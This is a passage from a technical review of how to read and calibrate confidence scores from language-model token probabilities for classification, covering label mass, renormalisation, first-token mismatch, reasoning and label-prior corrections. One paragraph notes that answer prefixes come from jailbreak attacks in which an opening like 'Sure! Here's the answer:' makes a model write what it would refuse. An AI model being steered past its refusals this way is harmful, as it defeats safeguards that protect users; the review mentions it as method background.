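| Instructions, with the answer between tags | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.002 |

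The questions are the same in every row. A raw score can never exceed the label mass, so with the second format the instruction-tuned models' average raw confidence was at most 0.36, however accurate their answers were. Müller and colleagues concluded that raw probabilities mostly reflected whether the model had understood the task format, though they had thought these values might express its general uncertainty. In their results, rescaling markedly improved the calibration of a Mistral base model.

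Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, reached a similar result with older models by showing them parts of a prompt separately. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, listing the answer options without the question raised average label mass from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised it by only another 3 percentage points but raised accuracy by 12 points. Label mass in these tests mainly measured whether the model could identify the allowed answers.

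If so, dropping label mass should improve discrimination. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested this on five open models. Four of the seven tasks were classification or multiple choice. In the other three, the model answered a question freely and then judged its own answer with "Yes" or "No".

| Model | Average AUROC, raw | Average AUROC, renormalised | Tasks where AUROC rose |
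|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.538 | 0.748 | 6 of 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.654 | 0.786 | 7 of 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.755 | 0.806 | 7 of 7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.799 | 0.810 | 5 of 7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.791 | 0.792 | 4 of 7 |

(For Gemma-3-12B, the paper's comparison gives a renormalised average of 0.771, but its seven task scores average 0.786.)

Renormalising raised AUROC in 29 of the 35 combinations, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one, so Xie and colleagues go too far when they write that the renormalised score "consistently outperforms" the raw one. But the falls were small. The largest was from 0.796 to 0.778, for Qwen3-30B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. On the same task, Gemma-3-4B's AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.788. A raw AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to have higher raw probabilities than correct ones. Since the renormalised score ranked the answers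 well, Gemma's label mass must have tended to be higher when its answer was wrong. GLM-4-9B's near-identical averages would be expected if its label mass barely varied.

Rescaling can recover a useful ranking even when the labels have very little probability. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined LM-Polygraph, a software library for measuring uncertainty. One of its methods asks a model whether its own answer is true and uses the raw probability of the word "True" as the confidence. But the prompt lists the choices as "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the three Qwen3 models they tested usually began their replies with a letter or a bracket. The median combined probability of "True" and "False" was at most 0.00000005. Averaged over the three models, the raw score had an AUROC of 0.503 on MMLU and 0.473 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Dividing the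 score by the combined probability of the two words raised the AUROC to 0.660 on MMLU and 0.860 on TriviaQA.

Rescaling also makes thresholds easier to use. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes a LinkedIn labelling system that, by default, accepts a label when the renormalised score for YES is at least 0.5. With two options, this selects the more probable answer. The same threshold on raw probabilities would reject a label when YES has a probability of 0.40 and NO has 0.10. According to the paper, rescaling over two tokens does not calibrate the score.

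### Synonyms outside the label set

The main objection to rescaling is that some of the discarded probability may be on other wordings of the labels. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that a model can split its probability among several ways of writing the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC". If only "computer" is in the label set, its probability is too low, and a label with fewer synonyms may score higher than it. Rescaling can't correct this because it preserves the ratios between labels. Holtzman and colleagues instead adjusted each option for its prior likelihood, much as the GPT-3 researchers had done on three datasets.

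The label mass limits how much damage synonyms can do. Wiegreffe and colleagues noted that the probability on synonyms cannot exceed 1 − *m*. Synonyms therefore cannot change the predicted label if

$$1 - m < P(\text{top label}) - P(\text{runner-up})$$

In one example, a model has to choose what someone should use to submerge themselves in water. It gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined probability with "puddle" would be only 0.45. When instruction-tuned models saw the answer options and two solved examples, synonyms could have changed at most 5% of the predictions on each of three datasets.

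The confidence score is easier to disturb than the label. Suppose someone identified every synonym and added its probability to the right label before rescaling. The corrected score *s* would then satisfy

$$P(\ell) \;\le\; s(\ell) \;\le\; P(\ell) + (1 - m)$$

The lower limit applies if all the discarded probability belongs to rival labels, and the upper limit if all of it belongs to *ℓ*. The raw probability is therefore the lowest value the corrected score could take. For the first review, the corrected score could be from 0.48 to 0.68, so 0.60 is a reasonable summary. For the second, it could be from 0.005 to 0.997, so 0.60 means very little without further evidence about the discarded tokens.

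*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) derives bounds on the risk of medical classifications when the classifier reports only some of its probabilities. The risk is uncertain because the unreported classes could be harmless or dangerous. In one example, two outputs look identical when the system reports only the leading class, but their full probabilities give risks of 0.013 and 0.277, the lowest and highest values possible given what was reported. Rescaling the reported probabilities hides this range and can raise or lower the estimated risk.

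Users can increase label mass, the total probability a model assigns to the labels, by listing the options in the prompt. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the options letters and included one solved example, label mass came close to 100% for all six models, but this didn't always improve the answers. Across prompts on MMLU, label mass and accuracy rose together for the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5, with a rank correlation of 1.00, but for the base model OPT 30B the correlation was −0.84. They recommend showing the options to instruction-tuned models but not to base models.

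### Does discarding synonyms inflate confidence?

Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, make a stronger claim, that discarding synonyms systematically makes a classifier overconfident. They call this renormalisation bias. Their alternative, Semantic Softmax, takes the *K* most probable tokens from the whole vocabulary and lets each token *v* count towards labels with a similar meaning. It measures similarity by the cosine between the tokens' output embeddings **E**, the vectors from which the model computes its logits. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Each token gets the weight

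$$w(v, \ell) = \max\bigl(0,\; \cos(\mathbf{E}_v, \mathbf{E}_\ell) - \tau\bigr)$$

and each label gets the score

$$P_{\text{sem}}(\ell) = \frac{\sum_{v \in \text{top } K} P(v)\, w(v, \ell)}{\sum_{k \in L} \sum_{v \in \text{top } K} P(v)\, w(v, k)}$$

Badhe and colleagues set *K* to 50 and the threshold *τ* to 0.8. A label's own token then has a weight of 0.2, a token with a similarity of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, and a token with a similarity below 0.8 doesn't count.

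The reported improvements from Semantic Softmax are large. With Qwen-3-1.7B on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, ECE fell from 0.574 to 0.069 and AUROC rose from 0.712 to 0.763. On Civil Comments, a set of online comments rated for toxicity, ECE fell from 0.482 to 0.108 for the same model and from 0.395 to 0.092 for Phi-4-mini, the only other model tested. Both models are small and classified poorly even with Semantic Softmax: their F1 scores, averaged over labels, were below 0.27 on GoEmotions and no higher than 0.451 on Civil Comments. Almost anything that lowers confidence will improve the ECE of a model that is often wrong but very confident, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

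The explanation is also incomplete, because adding synonyms can move the score either way. Suppose a model gives "Joy" a probability of 0.10 and "Sadness" 0.02, and that synonyms count in full:

| Synonyms of Joy | Synonyms of Sadness | Score for Joy |
|---|---|---|
| not counted | not counted | 0.10 / 0.12 = 0.83 |
| 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.28 / 0.45 = 0.62 |
| 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.54 = 0.93 |

In general, let *q* be the total probability of the synonyms and *r* the share of it that belongs to the top label. The corrected score is a weighted average of the renormalised score and *r*:

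$$s = \frac{m\,\hat{p} + q\,r}{m + q}$$

Discarding synonyms therefore inflates confidence only when the synonyms favour the top label less strongly than the label tokens do. In Badhe and colleagues' example, discarding them seems to lower confidence instead. A model would call a text "thrilling" but has to choose between Joy and Sadness. "Thrilling" is much closer to Joy, so counting it would make the model more confident in Joy.

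Rescaling may still tend to produce overconfidence on average. A label often ranks first partly because its particular token happens to be probable, an advantage its synonyms don't share. Testing this would require comparing *r* with the renormalised score over many texts, which Badhe and colleagues do not do. They also do not list the tokens that passed the similarity threshold.

The paper's test of different thresholds suggests that synonyms explain only part of the improvement. With *K* at 50, ECE was 0.184 at thresholds of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, which suggests that no synonyms passed even the lowest threshold. If only the labels' own tokens count, their equal weights cancel and the formula reduces to ordinary rescaling over the labels found among the 50 tokens. Yet ordinary rescaling had an ECE of 0.395 or more in the comparisons above. The model and dataset for the threshold test aren't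 given, but its F1 scores resemble those for Civil Comments. If that is the dataset, more than half of the improvement came from something other than synonyms.

One possible explanation is how the paper handles texts for which no label reaches the top 50. It doesn't specify a score for these texts, and assigning the labels equal probabilities, as Jian and colleagues do, would lower the average confidence. Reducing the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 did cut ECE from 0.184 to 0.115, so synonyms may well have helped, but by much less than the headline figures imply.

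### What low label mass can mean

The discarded probability may matter, so users should report label mass beside the renormalised score. Together, they bound the corrected score. For a whole dataset, the median label mass and the share of texts below some cutoff are enough to detect most formatting problems. Guo and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.5, below which most of the probability lies outside the labels.

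Low label mass has several possible causes, which the most probable tokens outside the label set can help to identify:

| Probable tokens outside the label set | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| "I", "Sorry" | A refusal | Record a refusal instead of a label |
| "The", "Answer", a space, a formatting mark | A preamble or a missing space | Start the reply for the model, or fix the spacing |
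| "neutral", "mixed", "unclear" | A missing option | Add the option to the label set |
| An answer to some other question | A misread instruction | Reword or reorder the prompt |

Models often write a preamble even when they have understood the task. When Cook and Song let models answer freely, some used bullet points or Markdown formatting, or wrote "Answer:" before the label. A missing option is more serious because a label that doesn't fit can get a high renormalised score. Suppose a user asks whether a weather bulletin is positive or negative, and the model gives "neutral" a probability of 0.90, "positive" 0.08 and "negative" 0.02. After rescaling, "positive" has a score of 0.80.

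Guo and colleagues showed a model a short note and a multiple-choice question, and asked how many out of 100 readers with only the note would answer correctly. The allowed forecasts were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. But the quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and the model often followed that instruction first. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost 1, while the five forecasts together had about five trillionths. Rescaling those five probabilities still produced a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, the rescaled forecasts had an AUROC of 0.493 for predicting whether a reader would be correct. Guo and colleagues then started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", which raised the median label mass above 0.5 on all nine models they checked. The AUROC for the three Qwen3 models rose to 0.615.

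The forecasts and the "True" or "False" judgements both had tiny label masses, but only the judgements ranked answers well after rescaling. A low label mass is therefore a reason to inspect the prompt and test the score on labelled examples, but not enough to show that the score is useless.

High label mass can be misleading too. Guo and colleagues added a space before each of five ratings in a prompt for grading summaries, which raised Qwen3-4B's label mass from 0.00001 to 0.994. But the space became the first token of every rating, so the first-token score could no longer tell the ratings apart. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) reports that InternVL, a model that answers questions about videos, followed the answer format even without the video. On one test, its two labels had 100% of the probability both with and without the video, but accuracy was 82% with it and 67% without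 it.

Constrained decoding hides cases where a model gives the labels little total probability, so users should measure this label mass before turning the constraint on. Müller and colleagues found that a Qwen3 reasoning model had no label among its 20 most probable tokens for 6,242 of the 25,316 questions, even with the first prompt format. Forcing a letter and allowing longer reasoning reduced that number to 58. They still chose the prompt by the label mass it produced without the constraint, reasoning that a model that has misunderstood the task will produce answers that are valid only in form.

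Label mass is less useful for finding individual errors. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tested seven models on two safety benchmarks, using 15 wordings of the same question. Inputs whose label mass varied more between wordings were misclassified more often in only 7 of the 14 model-benchmark combinations, no better than chance. Inputs whose raw probability for "unsafe" varied more were misclassified more often in all 14. A low label mass is thus a better reason to fix a prompt than to send a particular text to a reviewer.

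## Does the label token stand for the answer the model would write?

The label with the highest probability at the first position may differ from the answer the model writes. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a bare letter 10% of the time, with probability 0.06 for A and 0.04 for C. The other 90% of its replies begin with "Sure", and 80% of those go on to answer C. The renormalised score at the first position is 0.60 for A, but the model answers C in 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 76% of its replies.

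The low label mass would be a warning in this case. But a label token can also be probable because it begins an ordinary phrase. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is only an article. If the model is going to refuse, no label token stands for its answer.

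### Mismatch in early chat models

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the label token with the written answer in six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. The questions were 414 survey questions about public issues and the exam questions in MMLU. For each question, the researchers recorded the most probable option at the first position, then let the model write its full reply. A classifier with 99% accuracy on hand-labelled survey replies identified the option given in each reply.

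On the survey questions, the first-token answer and the written answer differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model. Much of this mismatch came from refusals, since that model refused up to 51.4% of the questions. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six, compared with asking them to select an option. Showing them a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" often increased it. With that sample, Llama 2 70B favoured C at the first position about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the single-letter instruction, although its written answers were spread more evenly.

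A follow-up by some of the same researchers, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added Google's Gemma 7B. The MMLU results from the two papers were:

| Model | Answers that differed | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
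| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

Guessing would get 25%, so judging Gemma by its first token made a fairly capable model look close to chance. Gemma usually began its reply by repeating "Answer:", so the letter was the third token. The problem was less visible with Mistral 7B v0.1, because its first-token and text accuracies were nearly equal even though the answers differed on 15.1% of the questions. Taking the label from the text and the confidence from the first token would have paired many labels with scores for a different answer.

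### Newer models

Mismatch seems to matter much less for recent models on plain classification tasks. Cook and Song tested eleven open models with reasoning turned off. Excluding two small Llama models, average accuracy was 0.724 when the models wrote labels freely and 0.723 when software restricted them to the label set. Eight of the nine models in those averages are from 2025 or 2026. Format errors were rare, and the smallest Gemma 4 model made them in 0.22% of its free replies and the largest in 0.01%. The two methods can reach similar accuracy while giving different labels to individual texts, as Mistral shows, but a mismatch as large as Gemma 7B's would probably have lowered accuracy.

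Multiple-choice questions with lettered options caused more trouble for models released in 2024. Cappelletti and colleagues checked how often a valid letter was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. They then started the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and checked again. On MMLU, this answer prefix had the following effects:

| Model | Letter came first, no prefix | Letter came first, with prefix | Accuracy among letters, no prefix | Accuracy among letters, with prefix |
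|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B was usually unlikely to start its answer with a letter, but the most probable letter was still correct 63.1% of the time. A model's release date doesn't reliably predict whether it will start with something else, so it is safer to have the model answer freely on a few hundred texts and compare the labels it writes with those chosen by log-probability.

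### Where to read the label

The easiest remedy is to add an answer prefix. It raised accuracy and improved calibration. Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error on MMLU, measured with a variant of ECE, fell from 0.206 to 0.129. The prefix also made it more likely that a letter was an answer rather than the start of a phrase. The ratios that Cappelletti and colleagues report imply that, in Phi-4's replies, about 84 different tokens followed a valid letter without the prefix and about four with it.

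The prefix doesn't always work. Even with it, Phi-4's most probable token on MMLU was usually not a letter, and Gemma-7B's accuracy on a set of moral choices fell from 77.5% to 64.3%. A better prompt can also achieve most of some of the largest gains. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 72.1% with the prefix, but asking the model to reply only with one of the options had already raised it to 70.2%. The same request lowered Mistral-Nemo's accuracy from 65.1% to 58.1%, so users have to test both the prefix and the prompt.

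A prefix can also hide refusals. Cappelletti and colleagues borrowed the technique from attacks on safety training, in which an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" gets a model to write something it would otherwise refuse to write. Someone classifying hate speech may want that effect, but the score then applies to the answer the model gives after the prefix, which may differ from the one it would have given without it.

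Reading the label later in the reply avoids having to supply the reply's opening words for the model. *Look at the Text* tried the third token for Gemma 7B and the second for Llama 2, whose replies began with a space. This made the scored answers slightly more stable when the questions' wording or layout changed, but still less stable than the written answers. A fixed position fails when a reply opens differently.

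JSON makes the label's position more predictable. Qi and Lerman read the label after the field name "stance" by searching the output for the first token that could begin one of their seven labels. In free text, such a search could stop at the article "A" in "A close reading suggests C" instead of the label "C". They also put the model's explanation in a field after the label, where it could not influence the label's probability. If the explanation comes first, the label's probability depends on it.

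The label should also come from the same reply that is scored. For a 70B Llama model, Qi and Lerman generated answers with one program and computed logits with another. The two programs agreed on the most common answer in 47 of 50 test conditions and differed by one step on the scale in the other three. That is probably close enough for averages, but a few individual scores could belong to a neighbouring label.

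Constrained output always produces a label, but that label may differ from the one the model would have written without the constraint. In the opening example, a constraint at the first position would block "Sure" and select A. In the tests by Cook and Song, the constraint lowered accuracy for JSON output from 0.723 to 0.715, a slightly larger drop than for plain text.

With labels of several tokens, constraints also change the odds between labels. *AdapTrack* (2025) derives the size of the change. Let *m*ᵢ(*s*) be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step *i* of a label *s* with *n* tokens. The constraint rescales the probabilities at every step, so the label's probability becomes

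$$P_{\text{constrained}}(s) = \frac{P(s)}{m_1(s)\, m_2(s) \cdots m_n(s)}$$

The constraint raises a label's probability whenever the model gives some probability to forbidden tokens at any position in the label. In the earlier agreement scale, this put "Strongly agree" ahead of "Agree", although "Agree" was more probable as a whole answer. With single-token labels, every label's probability is divided by the same number, so the odds between labels don't change.

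*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) proposes letting the model write a free draft before the constraint applies. In one of its examples, a constrained model gave the wrong number, 27, a probability of 0.46. After writing a draft, it gave the correct number, 14, a probability close to 1. This new probability may be a poor indicator of whether the answer is right, because the model had already worked out the answer in the draft.

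### Reasoning before the label

The same difficulty arises whenever a model reasons before it answers, either because the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought) or because it was trained to. By the time the model reaches the label, its reasoning usually points to one answer, so the label token has a probability near 1 even if another run would have reached a different label.

Let *x* be the prompt, *r* a chain of reasoning and *y* a label. The probability that the model ends up writing *y* is a sum over all the chains it might produce:

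$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

The final token gives only *P*(*y* | *x*, *r*) for the one chain the model happened to write. ("Sure" in the opening example is a very short *r*.) The full sum has far too many terms to compute, but a user can sample *K* chains at temperature 1 and average the results:

$$\hat{P}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(y \mid x, r_k)$$

Suppose seven of ten chains end with "yes" at a probability of 0.99 and three end with "no" at 0.99. The average probability of "yes" is (7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.70, whereas the score from any single chain would be 0.99 for its own answer.

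With only ten chains, the estimate here is rough, with a standard error of about 0.14. A hundred chains would reduce that to about 0.045. Averaging the probabilities is never less precise than counting the labels, because it removes the randomness of sampling the final label. But when the final probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, there is little randomness to remove, and counting would give a standard error of 0.145 instead of 0.142. Averaging helps more if some chains end undecided.

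Another way to approximate the sum is to vary one chain instead of sampling many. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) uses the model's attention weights to help select at most ten tokens of the reasoning. It replaces these one at a time with alternatives whose probability exceeds 0.01 and adds up the resulting answer probabilities. This takes less compute than sampling many full chains, but changing single tokens is unlikely to produce a completely different line of argument.

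### How far reasoning narrows the distribution

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the narrowing in model graders. The graders either rated each of two responses from 1 to 9 or chose the better one directly, with or without first writing a brief explanation. The researchers then compared the results with human preferences. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 such pairs, the standard deviation of the grader's distribution (with the scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and its accuracy were:

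| Grader and task | Spread, with reasoning | Spread, without | Accuracy, with reasoning | Accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ratings | 0.039 | 0.103 | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ratings | 0.060 | 0.101 | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o, direct choice | 0.002 | 0.065 | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct choice | 0.215 | 0.318 | 74.2% | 68.6% |

With two options, a top probability of 0.99 gives a standard deviation of 0.10. GPT-4o's standard deviation after reasoning averaged 0.002, so nearly all its choices had a top probability much closer to 1 than 0.99.

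The accuracies in the table use the mean of each distribution, so they fall when the distribution loses information. GPT-4o's most probable rating was slightly more accurate with reasoning (85.1%) than without it (84.0%). Reasoning may therefore improve the label while making the distribution around it less useful. Still, reasoning improved Llama's direct choices, and the smaller graders generally needed it for that task. The experiment used models from 2024 and one explanation per judgement, so it doesn't show how well an average over many explanations would do.

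*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested whether confidence could rank right answers above wrong ones in models that answer questions about images. It compared the raw probability of the answer's tokens with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the majority. The main measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model with a reasoning prompt, and a variant trained to reason.

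| Task | Answer probability: direct | Prompted | Trained | Agreement: direct | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| General knowledge | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| Expert exam questions | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| Visual mathematics | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

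Reasoning made the answer probability a worse guide to correctness on every task, including mathematics, where accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.4% with the prompt and to 80.3% with the trained variant. Agreement between chains usually became a better guide. The final probabilities are so often close to 1 that averaging them over ten chains should give about the same result as agreement.

The exception is naming a pet's breed, the task most like ordinary text classification. It needs little reasoning, and prompting the model to reason lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 76.2%. Reasoning also weakened both confidence scores, so sampling ten reasoning chains was worse than reading one direct answer. For simple labelling tasks, it therefore seems best to start with the direct label probability and add reasoning only if it clearly improves accuracy.

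### Why confidence rises for wrong answers too

Welch and colleagues attribute the effect to the model having already reached its answer in the reasoning. In one of their examples, a model measures an object as 3 inches when the correct answer is 2, and its confidence in 3 rises as the reasoning converges on that answer. Across their datasets, probabilities rose for wrong answers as well as right ones, which made them less useful for telling the two apart.

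To test this explanation, they took 3,900 written chains from the general-knowledge task, masked every mention of the final answer, and recomputed the probability of that answer. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 of direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised the ratio only to 0.210. Mentions of the answer therefore account for most of the loss on this task. The evidence from mathematics is less clear, because masking random tokens there also did considerable damage.

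*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument about stated confidence. It assumes that a model picks an answer at the start and never changes it. Each further step then tends to support that answer, so confidence grows with the length of the reasoning while the chance of being right stays the same. The assumption is strong, since one of the main reasons to let a model reason is so that it can abandon a bad first guess. Welch and colleagues also found that longer chains went with lower confidence, even after they controlled for correctness. Harder questions tend to produce longer chains, so this finding doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests that length alone isn't a good way to detect inflated scores.

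Not all reasoning models end up near certainty. Müller and colleagues found that the final label probabilities of OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral collapsed onto one option. Those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 remained spread out, and these two models were at least as well calibrated as their base models. Müller and colleagues suggest that the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 leaves several options open, though they could not test which part of the training causes this. The result for Qwen3 seems at odds with the poor rankings from its image-reading relative. However, one study measured calibration and the other ranking, and the tasks differed, so neither finding establishes how a given model will behave on a new task.

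### Combining the scores before and after reasoning

According to *CALIBER* (2026), confidence before reasoning estimates whether the model will probably solve the question, while confidence after reasoning estimates whether the answer it reached is correct. A user can keep both scores. If "yes" has a probability of 0.55 before reasoning and the label after reasoning has 0.99, the first score still shows that the text looked difficult.

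*StartLux-Decision* (2026) uses the first score to decide whether reasoning is worth the extra computation. Its model answers directly when the top label probability reaches a threshold and reasons otherwise. The returned scores therefore come from both direct and reasoned answers, and direct answers scored 0.95 may not be right as often as reasoned answers with the same score. For this reason, the paper distinguishes the calibration of single predictions from that of the answers the whole system returns.

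*GLiDE* (2026) does the reasoning during training instead. A teacher model's probabilities for each option are recorded before and after reasoning, and a student model is trained to produce a distribution without reasoning. If the teacher was already confident before reasoning, its first distribution becomes the target. Otherwise the target is the average of the two, so 0.60 before reasoning and 0.99 after would give about 0.80. Averaging stops one confident chain from training the student to be nearly certain about a difficult text. It does not estimate the sum over chains, because it uses only one chain and gives half the weight to the distribution from before reasoning.

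## How do label names, their order and the prompt bias the score?

Even when a label token represents the intended answer, much of its probability can come from something other than the text being classified. A model may give "positive" a higher probability because the word is common, or because the last example in the prompt had that label. The label prior is a model's preference for a label before it is given the text. Renormalising the label probabilities doesn't remove this prior, because it preserves the ratios between them.

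A simple way to describe this is to multiply the prior, *π*(*ℓ*), by the support *e*(*ℓ*, *x*) that the text *x* gives to the label:

$$\hat{p}(\ell \mid x) = \frac{\pi(\ell)\, e(\ell, x)}{\sum_{k \in L} \pi(k)\, e(k, x)}$$

With two labels, the prior adds a constant to the log-odds:

$$\log \frac{\hat{p}(a \mid x)}{\hat{p}(b \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} + \log \frac{e(a, x)}{e(b, x)}$$

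Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 and "negative" 0.20 before it reads a review. A review that supports both labels equally still scores 0.80 for "positive", entirely because of this prior. The formula assumes that the prior is the same for every text, which is only roughly true.

### Where the prior comes from

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (*Calibrate Before Use*, 2021) traced much of GPT-3's instability to its label names and the examples in the prompt. On DBPedia, which has equal numbers of texts on each of 14 topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". In general, it chose labels more often if their names were common on the web (a correlation of 0.67).

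GPT-3 was also biased towards labels that appeared often or late among the examples. When the prompt contained three positive reviews and then a negative one, a small version of the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half of the test set was positive. With another prompt, swapping the order of two examples cut its accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

When options are lettered, a model can also prefer an option for its letter, such as A, or for its position, such as first. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that the letter mattered more and that the effect of position varied between models and tasks. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more on legal questions with four options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters,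 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. It avoided the first position whatever the symbol, so replacing the letters would not have helped.

The space before a letter also affects the score, though it may not favour one option over another. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the natural next token is a space and letter joined together, but if the prompt already ends with a space, it is the letter alone. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) compared the two conventions on MMLU with 15 open models. Treating the space and letter as one token raised accuracy for every model, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and lowered ECE for 12 of them. Gemma 3 4B's ECE fell from 0.074 to 0.017. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a short text, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points. The joined token is the better default because the tokenizer produces it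 in ordinary text.

Prompt layout can matter even more. Putting the options before the question lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 63.9% to 48.0% with the joined token.

### Dividing by the score for an empty input

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The user replaces the text with something empty, such as "N/A", leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged and reads the label probabilities. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A". If an empty input ∅ supports every label equally, its scores are the prior. Dividing by them and renormalising leaves only the support from the text:

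$$q(\ell \mid x) = \frac{\hat{p}(\ell \mid x) \,/\, \hat{p}(\ell \mid \varnothing)}{\sum_{k \in L} \hat{p}(k \mid x) \,/\, \hat{p}(k \mid \varnothing)}$$

Suppose a review scores 0.70 for "positive" and 0.30 for "negative", while the empty input scores 0.80 and 0.20. The ratios are 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875 and 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.37 and 0.63, so the predicted label flips to "negative". This makes sense because reading the review lowered the score for "positive" from 0.80 to 0.70. With two labels, the correction amounts to moving the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to the empty input's score, here 0.80. (The formula in the paper puts the ratios through a softmax, which gives the same label but scores of 0.35 and 0.65.)

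The correction often raised accuracy considerably. On AG News, a set of news articles on four topics, the largest GPT-3's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9% without any examples in the prompt. The choice of empty input also affected accuracy. On movie reviews, a smaller GPT-3 had an accuracy of 66.5% without the correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input and 79.4% with "the man." Averaging over several empty inputs, as Zhao and colleagues did, makes the correction less dependent on any one of them.

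Despite its name, contextual calibration is not meant to make confidence match accuracy, as Zhao and colleagues note. It shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, whereas an overconfident model typically has log-odds that are too large in both directions. The correction can even raise confidence. If the empty input had scored 0.20 for "positive" instead of 0.80, the review's 0.70 would have become 0.90. Zhao and colleagues reported accuracy but not ECE, so their results don't show that calibration improved.

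The correction also fails when the "empty" input itself favours one label. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes this on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both are "N/A", the model leans towards "entailment", probably because the two match. Real pairs don't match in this way, so dividing their scores by the "N/A" scores distorts the results. This lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%. Random words from the task's own texts, a less artificial input, also lowered accuracy, to 65.6%.

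### Estimating the prior from real texts

Batch calibration, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose instead, needs no empty input. It averages each label's probability over *M* unlabelled texts from the task:

$$\hat{\pi}(\ell) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat{p}(\ell \mid x_i)$$

The user then divides each text's scores by these averages and renormalises. This requires no extra runs of the model, and about ten texts were enough for good results. (Zhou and colleagues treat subtracting the mean log-probability as equivalent, but that divides by the geometric mean, which can differ from the average above.) Their comparison covered 13 tasks, with one example per class in the prompt:

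| Correction | PaLM 2-S, average accuracy | PaLM 2-L, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Empty input | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Random words | 65.0% | 76.9% |
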